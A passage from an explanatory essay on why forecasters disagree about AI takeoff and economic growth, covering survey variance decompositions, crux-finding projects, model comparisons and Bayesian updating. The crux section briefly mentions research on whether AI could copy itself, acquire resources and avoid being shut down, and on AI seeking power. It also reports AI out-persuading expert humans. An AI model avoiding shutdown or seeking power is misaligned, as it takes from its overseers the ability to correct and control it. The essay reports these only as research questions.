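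It then split the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, according to where it came from. Imagine picking a growth rate in three steps: first a scenario, then an economist, then one of the growth rates that this economist thinks possible in that scenario. With Y for growth, R for the scenario and I for the economist, the law of total variance gives

V[Y] = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

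V stands for variance and E for an average. The first term is each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario. The second is disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario. The third comes from the difference in average growth between scenarios. The team splits this third term into each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are.

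The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent in it and 2 percent otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent in it and 2.4 percent otherwise. The pair's average is 7.6 percent growth in the rapid scenario, where A counts for more because A thinks it likelier, and 2.24 percent otherwise. To isolate the disagreement about capability, apply each forecaster's probabilities to these shared averages:

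A: 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24 = 4.38

B: 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.9 × 2.24 = 2.78

The gap between 4.38 and 2.78 accounts for 11 percent of the total variance. Disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3 percent, so Cunningham would be right about A and B.

He would be wrong about the economists in the survey. The table shows how much of the variance in their forecasts of growth and labour participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) each source accounts for.

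| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour participation, 2030 | Labour participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

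For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about its capability. The pattern is similar in the other groups. Among respondents from AI companies and policy research, disagreement about effects accounts for 62 percent of the variance in labour participation in 2050, and disagreement about capability for 0.7 percent. Disagreement about capability accounts for at most 0.8 percent of the variance in any outcome for any group.

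More than four fifths of the variance in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. The typical economist put growth to 2030 somewhere between 1 and 4 percent a year, a range that covers most of what colleagues predicted.

Economists and AI specialists differ more among themselves than the two groups differ from each other. Every group's median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent. The medians were further apart for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, at 3.5 percent for the economists and 5.3 percent for the AI specialists.

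### Why 0.3 percent is probably too low

Several features of the calculation reduce the share it assigns to capability. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios may reduce it the most. The team had to merge them because respondents had given low and high figures only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. Economists disagreed more about the slow scenario than about the rapid one. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent, and the rapid scenario between 7 and 20 percent.

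Two economists could agree about AI's effects and both give the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent, but give the slow scenario 17 and 60 percent. Using the median growth forecasts above, they would expect growth of about 2.5 and 2.2 percent, respectively, in the merged scenario. This gap comes entirely from their views about capability, but the calculation counts it as disagreement about effects. A rough estimate from the published medians and quartiles is that counting such gaps as disagreement about capability would raise capability's share for 2030 growth from 0.3 to about 2 percent and lower the share for effects from 16 to about 14 percent. Disagreement about effects would still be six or seven times as large as disagreement about capability.

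The team also had to drop some people's answers as inconsistent. If someone thinks rapid progress fairly likely and expects it to transform the economy, their overall forecast must have a wide range, and some people gave a narrow one. This removes people for whom capability matters a lot. In the paper's appendix, the team dropped 7 percent of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 but 38 percent of the public's. (The paper is inconsistent about the economists. Across all questions, the text gives a range of 11 to 21 percent and the appendix gives 6 to 16.)

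The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists can imagine the same AI in 2030 but different AI in 2049, and any resulting difference in their forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. This could explain part of the increase for labour participation from 11.6 to 39.7 percent.

Karger, Kuusela and their colleagues also point out that two people who assume "rapid" progress may picture different abilities, because each scenario combines many, from programming to washing dishes. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one person might picture AI that barely qualifies while another pictures something far more capable. The team doubts that this matters much, because the written explanations that departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

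### When capability would matter more

Even if this calculation were done perfectly, the result would depend on how large people think AI's effects are. Suppose everyone agrees that rapid progress would add 1.2 percentage points to growth, slightly more than the economists' answers imply. An economist who gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and one who gives it 20 percent would then differ by 0.13 × 1.2, or about 0.16 points, in their overall forecasts. If everyone agreed instead that rapid progress would add 25 points, the same two probabilities would produce forecasts more than 3 points apart.

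The variance from disagreement about capability grows with the square of the growth that rapid progress is expected to add. If the economists kept the same probabilities and the same amount of disagreement about effects, but thought rapid progress would add about 7 points, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally large. At 25 points, disagreement about capability would be more than ten times as large as disagreement about effects. In practice, people who expected such large effects would probably disagree more about their size.

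A second survey shows how little AI capability matters to growth forecasts when people expect its effects to be small. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of its questions to another panel. The panel's 54 economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent, twice the figure in the main survey, but their median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both surveys. Their forecast for the late 2040s was higher than in the main survey, at 3.0 percent compared with 2.5. Part of the difference may come from who was on each panel.

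Cunningham's claim could therefore be right about forecasters who think that AI able to do everything would make growth explode, for whom the important question is when such AI will arrive. The survey included few of them, and the team capped the pooled growth distributions at 10 percent a year so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap matters most for the AI specialists, a quarter of whom expected growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s after rapid progress. The economists' 0.3 percent doesn't measure the dispute between, say, Kokotajlo and Acemoglu.

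### Values and structure on both sides

The survey separates capability from effects, not parameter values from structure. People can disagree about parameter values or structure when forecasting either capability or effects, as some of the earlier cases show.

| | Different values | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability | whether the time horizon now doubles every 4 or 4.5 months | whether chips or large experiments are the input to AI research |
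| AI's effects | whether AI is profitable in 23 or 50 percent of the tasks it can help with | whether growth returns to its old rate after firms adopt AI |

Even a single disagreement over parameter values can involve both what AI can help with and where using it is profitable. Aghion and Bunel made two especially large changes to Acemoglu's inputs, and one concerns the first question while the other concerns the second.

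The same is true of the economists' explanations for their forecasts. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth from very capable AI was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. One economist might mean that adoption takes thirty years where a colleague assumes ten. Another might mean that organisations can reorganise only a fixed amount of work each year, however capable AI becomes. Both would enter a low growth rate for the survey's rapid scenario, and the 16.1 percent includes both.

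At least three quarters of the economists expected growth of 2.9 percent or more by 2030 in the rapid scenario, and at least three quarters expected 2.2 percent or less in the slow one. So at least half of them forecast growth at least 0.7 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. This suggests that these economists think AI's ability affects growth, but only weakly, at least over five years. Chloe, the invented sceptic, thinks it has no effect. The answers don't show whether these economists would accept a task-automation model with low parameter values or would prefer another model.

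Researchers could learn more by asking each economist more conditional questions, such as how the rapid forecast would change if firms adopted AI twice as quickly, or if every legal obstacle disappeared.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project to find out what would reduce disagreement. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other members of the effective altruism community.

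The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median probability of catastrophe was 0.10 percent among the sceptics and 25 percent among the concerned. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Some of the concerned participants who had lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk since GPT-4, not because of the discussions. Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain why the estimates moved so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

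The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. Nearly all of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. For each candidate crux, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how high they would then put the risk of catastrophe. From these estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart a sceptic and a concerned participant should expect to be once they knew the answer.

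One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents on this measure started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected learning the answer to narrow the gap to 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5 percent.

The figures for individuals are small too. In the report's example, a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and finds a question with a 20 percent chance of a worrying answer. A worrying answer would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37 percent, and a reassuring one would lower it to 0.41 percent. This was a good question by the project's standards, but neither answer would bring the sceptic's estimate anywhere near 20 percent.

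A good crux should have closed much more of the gap if the two groups had disagreed mainly about something observable by 2030. Their best questions were usually about different subjects. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how AI alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed new lethal technologies or whether AI systems sought power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

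The failure to find a better crux doesn't prove that the disagreement was structural, because people can also disagree about values that are impossible to observe by 2030, such as how well AI labour will replace human labour when there is a hundred times as much AI labour. The participants' reasoning is better evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected people to be in a similar position once AI was much more capable. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. These differences in how people get from evidence to a forecast fit the definition of structural disagreement better than that of parameter disagreement.

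The project's closest equivalent to a takeoff question was when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. As in the later survey of economists, people who agreed fairly closely about capability disagreed about what would follow. The groups may agree less about capability than this suggests, because they could expect very different dates before 2100.

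This is limited evidence about takeoff. The project had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, and its main question was about extinction. It also took place in 2023, when AI was far less capable. Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to look for better cruxes, which may well exist.

### Running rival models on the same inputs

Researchers need models as well as opinions to directly compare disagreement about parameter values with disagreement about structure. Gillingham and colleagues did this for climate economics in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), which compared six models that connect economic growth, carbon emissions and warming. They varied the same three inputs in each model: population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the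 air doubles).

The modelling teams first ran their models on the same grid of input values. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to each model's results so they could calculate many more cases without running the full models again. They drew the three inputs at random from the same probability distributions for every model. Any variation in a single model's results across draws therefore came from the input values, and any variation between models on the same draw came from the models themselves. Uncertainty about the input values mattered more than differences between the models.

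To apply this to takeoff, suppose there are two models. In model A, AI automates research, which then transforms the economy. In model B, institutions determine how fast the economy changes. Each modeller runs their model with two sets of admissible parameter values and records the number of years until the economy has transformed.

Model A gives 3 and 5 years, with an average of 4. Model B gives 30 and 40 years, with an average of 35. The overall average is 19.5 years. Each model's average is 15.5 years from the overall average, so the variance due to structure is 15.5², or about 240. Model A's results are each 1 year from its own average and model B's are each 5 years from its own, so the variance due to parameter values is (1² + 5²)/2, or 13. Structure accounts for 240 of the total variance of 253, or about 95 percent.

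Now suppose the person who runs model A rereads the evidence and decides that it also allows a much weaker feedback loop, which gives 30 years instead of 5. Structure's share of the disagreement falls to 45 percent, even though no equation has changed.

| Models and their results in years | Variance from values | Variance from structure | Structure's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 and 5), B (30 and 40) | 13 | 240 | 95% |
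| A (3 and 30), B (30 and 40) | 104 | 86 | 45% |
| A (3 and 5), C (4 and 8) | 2.5 | 1 | 29% |
| A (3 and 5), C (4 and 8), B (30 and 40) | 10 | 201 | 95% |

The change in model A is realistic because estimates of the return to research effort vary widely. Comparing only the headline forecasts of a task-automation model and one that predicts a slower takeoff therefore exaggerates how much of the disagreement is structural, since the modellers' best guesses may be far apart even when their admissible ranges overlap.

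The last two rows of the table add model C, another model in which AI automates research. Between A and C, structure accounts for 29 percent of the variance. Adding model B raises the share to 95 percent. The choice of models can therefore determine which kind of disagreement appears larger. This also limits what the climate study shows about takeoff, because its six models had different equations but belonged to one tradition of modelling. A comparison of six task-automation models might also find that parameter values matter more than structure, but that would not be evidence about the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor.

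The climate modellers also kept their own settings for everything except the three shared inputs, so some of the variance between their models must have come from values that nobody varied. This would be a serious problem for takeoff, because rival models share few inputs. They could all use the same growth in computing power, but GATE has no input for research taste, and the models of AI companies have none for how much work hospitals can reorganise in a year. Each modeller would have to vary such inputs separately, over a range that a critic would accept as fair. Somebody would also have to write a model for Narayanan and Kapoor, who haven't published one.

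Researchers would also need to choose the outcome carefully. In some runs the economy never transforms, so if the outcome is the time until transformation, a single such run makes the variance infinite. They could instead use whether the economy transforms within 20 years. In the second row of the table, the results would then be one yes and one no for model A and two noes for model B, and structure's share would be 33 percent instead of 45. Two models can also give the same date for different reasons, so a useful comparison would include conditional forecasts.

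The takeoff studies described so far make only part of this comparison. Tadepalli's Sobol shares rank the inputs to a single model. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), Epoch AI designed GATE to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI, but combining both sides' assumptions in one model doesn't measure how far its results differ from a rival model's.

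The AI Futures Project has come closest to measuring which kind of disagreement is larger, though for the arrival of the Automated Coder rather than takeoff. Changing the shape of the time horizon trend moved Kokotajlo's date by five years, while adopting two of Lifland's parameter values moved it by a year and a half. This suggests that the shape of the trend mattered more than the values on which the two forecasters differed. But the comparison is limited because one forecaster chose the alternative shape, two friendly colleagues supplied the values, and everything else in the model stayed the same.

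## What new evidence does to each kind of disagreement

Surveys and model comparisons show how far apart forecasters are at one moment. Whether new evidence changes that gap depends heavily on what they disagree about.

Ana thinks time horizons double every 4 months, and Ben thinks they double every 7. Suppose each considers an error of 1 month typical for their own estimate, and METR then publishes a measurement of 5.5 months with a typical error of half a month. If their uncertainty is bell-shaped, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, gives each of them a weighted average of their old estimate and the measurement. Each weight is one divided by the square of the error, so the measurement counts four times as much as either old estimate. Ana moves to 5.2 months and Ben to 5.8. The gap shrinks from 3 months to 0.6, and would have done so whatever value METR had found. After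 five such measurements, the gap would be about four days.

Chloe, who doubts that longer time horizons lead to 20 percent growth, can accept all five measurements. They are about as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so however precise they are, they give her no reason to change her mind.

Odds are the easiest way to calculate how evidence affects a disagreement like hers. A probability of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, and a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is then

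new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one view than under another. Suppose one forecaster gives Ana's framework a 90 percent chance of being right and another gives it 10 percent.

| Likelihood ratio in favour of the framework | Forecaster who starts at 90% | Forecaster who starts at 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
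| 1.2 | 92% | 12% | 80 points |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 30 points |
| 400 (two independent observations of 20) | 99.97% | 98% | 2 points |

The believer's odds start out 81 times as high as the doubter's and remain so as long as the two agree on every likelihood ratio. To bring the doubter to 90 percent, the evidence has to multiply the doubter's odds by 81. Two observations with a ratio of 20 are more than enough. With a ratio of 1.2, it takes 25 independent observations.

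Evidence can settle a structural disagreement only if the rival frameworks give clearly different probabilities to something observable and the forecasters agree on what those probabilities are.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different beliefs who watch the same stream of data will eventually agree about what comes next, as long as neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. More exactly, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero.

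QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this kind of convergence with a coin that may be biased. One person starts as if they had already seen 1 head and 8 tails, so they expect heads 11 percent of the time. The other starts as if they had seen 8 heads and 1 tail, so they expect heads 89 percent of the time. If 6 of the first 10 flips were heads, they would then expect 37 and 74 percent. In a simulation of 600 flips, about 64 percent came up heads, and by the end their expectations for the next flip differed by about one percentage point.

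They take much longer to agree about everything else. After the 600 flips, they still gave probabilities 23 points apart to some event in the coin's long-run future. By QuantEcon's approximation, shrinking that difference to one point would take about 340,000 flips.

If one person had been certain that the coin was fair, no number of flips would have changed their mind, because odds of zero on a biased coin stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Similarly, a forecaster who only works inside one framework and gives its rivals no weight can't learn that a rival is right, but one who gives that rival 10 percent can.

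The theorem is about agreement on future observations. People who argue about takeoff mostly care about something behind the observations, such as whether automated research will transform the economy. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that agreement on the observations doesn't guarantee agreement on what lies behind them. (Their first author is the economist who made the low growth forecast.)

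Acemoglu and colleagues consider two people who see the same signals and want to know which of two states the world is in. In the usual model, both people know how often each signal occurs in each state, so enough signals reveal the state. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, both are slightly unsure of these frequencies. They still learn exactly how often each signal occurs, but they may disagree forever about what that frequency implies about the state.

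Suppose Ana and Chloe both start at 50 percent on whether automated research will transform the economy. Over many years, they find that an AI company announces a striking result in 70 percent of months. Ana thinks that frequency is 50 times as likely if a transformation is coming. Chloe thinks it is twice as likely if none is coming, because companies selling ordinary products announce a lot of striking results. Ana ends up at 98 percent and Chloe at 33 percent. They agree on how likely an announcement is next month, so more months of the same data won't bring their estimates closer.

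Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in any version of the usual model, adding even a vanishingly small amount of doubt about the signals can produce lasting disagreement. Each person is then nearly certain of learning the truth, but also nearly certain that the disagreement will last. The result depends on the kind of doubt. In their main example, disagreement can last if the probability of extreme misreadings of the signals falls off slowly, as under a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as under a bell curve.

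Two people's opinions can also converge for a long time before they diverge. Early data carry only coarse information, which both people interpret in nearly the same way. Their differences appear when they begin to rely on finer details. Growing agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agreement will last.

One of their examples fits AI benchmarks well. A university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with five papers there impresses her more than one with three, but a candidate with 2,000 would make her begin to doubt what she had heard about the journal. After a long run of record test scores, one person may likewise conclude that AI is becoming very capable, and another that the tests are poor.

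### Two days without a near-term disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop with people from both camps. Thomas Larsen of AI 2027, Sayash Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted the joint statement that Asterisk published, and both sides revised it until it represented their views. Besides their agreement about strong AGI, it contains several predictions.

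| Joint prediction | Date | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system, without tuning for each test, outscores the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 2027 or 2028 | possible |
| AI does the same on the ARC-AGI puzzles, including the third version | 2027 or 2028 | possible |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | end of 2029 | would not be very surprising |
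| Strong AGI doesn't exist yet | before 2029 | probable |
| People still do most jobs, and AI can't independently discover new science | early 2029 | probable |

Progress on the puzzles has been fast. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this Anthropic model scored 97.5 percent on the first version. On the third version, the best AI score was about half a percent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

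These results barely help to choose between the two sides, because both had allowed for them. "Possible" isn't a probability, but suppose AI 2027 would have given such scores a 60 percent chance and Narayanan and Kapoor would have given them 50 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which would raise a doubter's confidence in AI 2027 from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

The two sides also disagreed in advance about what the results would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks measure the wrong thing, so a system with superhuman scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, might still be unable to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard some tests, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

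The doubts about SWE-bench turned out to be partly right, though for a simpler reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Given these flaws, a perfect score would be a reason to suspect the test.

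The prediction about new science already looks doubtful, more than two years before its deadline. Li and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving a problem about these equations, said the problem was apparently settled, though its formal evaluation will take time. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, many with computer-checkable proofs. It withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

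Whether this counts depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. Narayanan could reasonably reply that mathematics is like chess, because an AI can check a proof without waiting for a trial or a customer. But the joint statement makes no exception for mathematics. If the prediction fails, that will count against both sides, though less against the AI 2027 side, which said it only barely agreed that the world would look much the same in early 2029.

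### Questions that a framework doesn't answer

A likelihood ratio requires a probability of the evidence from each side, and a framework often doesn't imply one. The normal technology view, for instance, doesn't imply any particular score on a puzzle test. Narayanan and Kapoor may have opinions about test scores, but someone could share their framework and expect different scores.

New evidence can cause disputes over who deserves credit. Suppose one forecaster expects AI companies' revenue to climb steadily until AI transforms the economy, and another expects a sudden takeoff after a discovery nobody has made yet. Revenue then climbs, which the first forecaster had given an 80 percent chance. If the second had spread their probability evenly over four possible outcomes, they gave this one 25 percent, and the likelihood ratio is 3.2 in favour of the gradual view.

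The second forecaster can object that they never spread their probability evenly. Their belief in a sudden takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of existing products, so they would have estimated it from market sizes, as anyone else would, and might also have said 80 percent, which would make the ratio 1. This objection is fair as long as revenue stays modest, but it fails once AI without the missing discovery earns enough to begin transforming the economy, because the takeoff is then no longer sudden.

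An outsider can't tell after the fact which probabilities the second forecaster would have given. Forecasters can prevent this dispute by stating a probability for each possible result beforehand, based on everything they believe, not only their framework. The joint statement mostly lacks such probabilities.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that many of their opponents would reject. In their essay, quoted in the AI as Normal Technology guide, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. On forecasting, they are most confident when the comparison is with teams of people who have simple automated tools.

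Both predictions follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that few real tasks are like chess. Some of the error in any forecast is irreducible, meaning nobody could remove it with the information available. They think good teams are already close to this minimum error. The minimum can change, for example when polling improves.

An AI win in an open tournament such as the Metaculus Cup, where entrants forecast current events, is usually weak evidence against this. Suppose every question has a true probability of 70 percent, a perfect AI forecasts 70 percent and a good team forecasts 65. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average the AI scores 0.2100 and the team 0.2125. The AI's lead would take about 1,300 independent questions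 to reach twice its standard error, so on a few dozen questions luck could easily decide who comes first.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, even a perfect AI would have only a small lead over trained teams, so a large and repeated lead would be strong evidence against them. The test also needs a rule about whether the human team may consult the same AI. If it may, the team can copy the AI's forecast and tie, which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

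The persuasion prediction has already had a harder test, against trained people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. They also report that it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations, which is a meaningful difference.

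Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right, but that now depends on its phrase about self-interest. A donation costs the giver money, but people often give to causes they care about and are glad afterwards. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster acts against their own interest much more clearly. The evidence weakens the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself, because their account of chess-like tasks gives no reason why AI should far outperform experts at getting people to donate but not at getting them to do something foolish.

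The result also matters for the speed of adoption. Alexander expects a superintelligent system to help remove the obstacles to its own use, partly by persuading officials. The experiment makes the persuasion step in his argument more plausible, though raising donations is very different from getting a ministry to change its rules. Chloe would still want to see such persuasion make an institution reorganise faster.

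### An assistant that works out of the box

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan discussed what would change his mind. He said it "would definitely be a big shift" if 2025 or 2026 brought a general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation, well enough that he would want to use it.

The reason is that such an assistant would have to overcome several barriers at once. It would need to be reliable, understand its context, be cheap enough and resist prompt injection (instructions to the AI hidden in a web page or email). After GPT-4 came out in 2023, many people expected useful agents within weeks because they thought ability was the only barrier. If all the barriers fell within a year or two, even for one application, Narayanan would want to know why it happened so fast.

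The assistant's appearance would be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose it has a 40 percent chance of existing by the end of 2026 if AI 2027 is right, and a 10 percent chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 4, and someone who gave the AI 2027 view 10 percent moves to 31 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, and that person moves only to 7 percent. AI 2027's authors have in any case agreed that AI might still fail to book flights reliably in 2029.

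Cotra and Narayanan also discussed evidence about how the assistant learns. The speed limit depends on AI having to learn in real organisations. This assumption would be much weaker if training on games and simulations carried over to open-ended work, or if a company developed any real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. The evidence would count even if the system were too slow and expensive to sell, because Narayanan doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

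These tests distinguish the frameworks much better than benchmark scores do, because they concern the step the two sides disagree about, from the laboratory to the real world. But they are hard to run, because outsiders can't show that a skill carried over from games without knowing what the AI trained on, and companies don't publish that.

Cotra also asked what Narayanan would think if he looked inside an AI company and saw AI systems working at the level of team leaders, making purchases and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research is a step toward that scenario, but it covers only one kind of work, while Cotra's question was about trust in AI across very broad areas.

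### The dispute over present adoption

Forecasters disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now, which should be easier to agree on than the future. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that as evidence comes out, "each side seems to be getting more certain of their interpretation".

One popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison misleading. Social networks start slowly because they are useless to people whose friends haven't joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription. Threads, a social network built on Instagram's user base, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT at first but then disappointed. ChatGPT's growth also slowed, and it apparently had about 200 million users a year later.

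Their main objection is that access isn't adoption. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but adoption depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They admit that AI feels different from earlier technologies, and no longer dismiss this as an illusion. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. With AI, everyone has to decide whether to adopt each new use as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide against it.

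Both sides can cite more recent figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, cover a Census question about whether firms use AI. The share of American firms that said yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take another four to five years. A firm counts even if it uses AI very little. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

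Ana may read these figures as rapid adoption with profits to follow, and Chloe as widespread experiments that have changed little. Suppose Ana thinks the figures are three times as likely if AI is spreading unusually fast as if it isn't, and Chloe thinks the reverse. If Ana starts out 70 percent confident that AI is spreading unusually fast and Chloe 30 percent, they end at about 88 and 13 percent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet the same data have almost doubled the gap between them.

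They could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on what to measure, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI or the number of firms that have reorganised a department around it. Even then, some might not accept an average. Cotra told Narayanan that he seemed to be asking when the most cautious adopters would replace their last workers, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. Slow growth in the average firm's use of AI is good evidence about the cautious adopters but little evidence about AI companies that use their own models for research.

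### How soon an observer could see acceleration

Many forecasters hope the data will at least show whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. The test by Li and colleagues described earlier favours the observer, who sees every improvement and only has to choose between steady progress and one particular rate of acceleration.

The table gives their results for an r of about 1.39, with initial progress equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. The last column shows the time left before software efficiency would become infinite.

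| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer notices the explosion early if progress consists of many small steps, but if there are only a few large ones, most of the explosion is over before there is enough evidence to recognize it. Li and colleagues offer the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, partly because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is.

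With small steps, the number of improvements needed is about

n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is the approximate fraction by which each improvement raises the pace of the next. The difference between steady and accelerating progress grows with every step, and the evidence from each step grows with the square of that difference. The total evidence therefore grows with the cube of the number of steps, so it is very weak at first and then builds quickly.

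Weak acceleration takes much longer to detect. If r is 1.04 instead of 1.39 and each improvement adds 1 percent, the formula gives about 590 improvements, which would take nearly three years. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace probably needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too weak to detect from the data.

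Real observers also can't see individual improvements. These are hard to count, as in OpenAI's mathematics release, where the manuscripts formed only 372 groups of related results. Counting new AI models or research papers has the same problem, since a paper may contain several useful ideas or none.

Even a successful test would settle only whether the feedback loop is accelerating, which depends on the value of a parameter within one model. It would not settle how the explosion ends. In a second model, Li and colleagues assume that each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI systems that do the research. Efficiency then never becomes infinite in a finite time, however short the delay and however high r is. Progress still becomes extraordinarily fast with a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, because the total number of doublings itself doubles about every six months. Two observers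 who agree about r would therefore have different expectations if only one of them included the delay.

### The promised indicators

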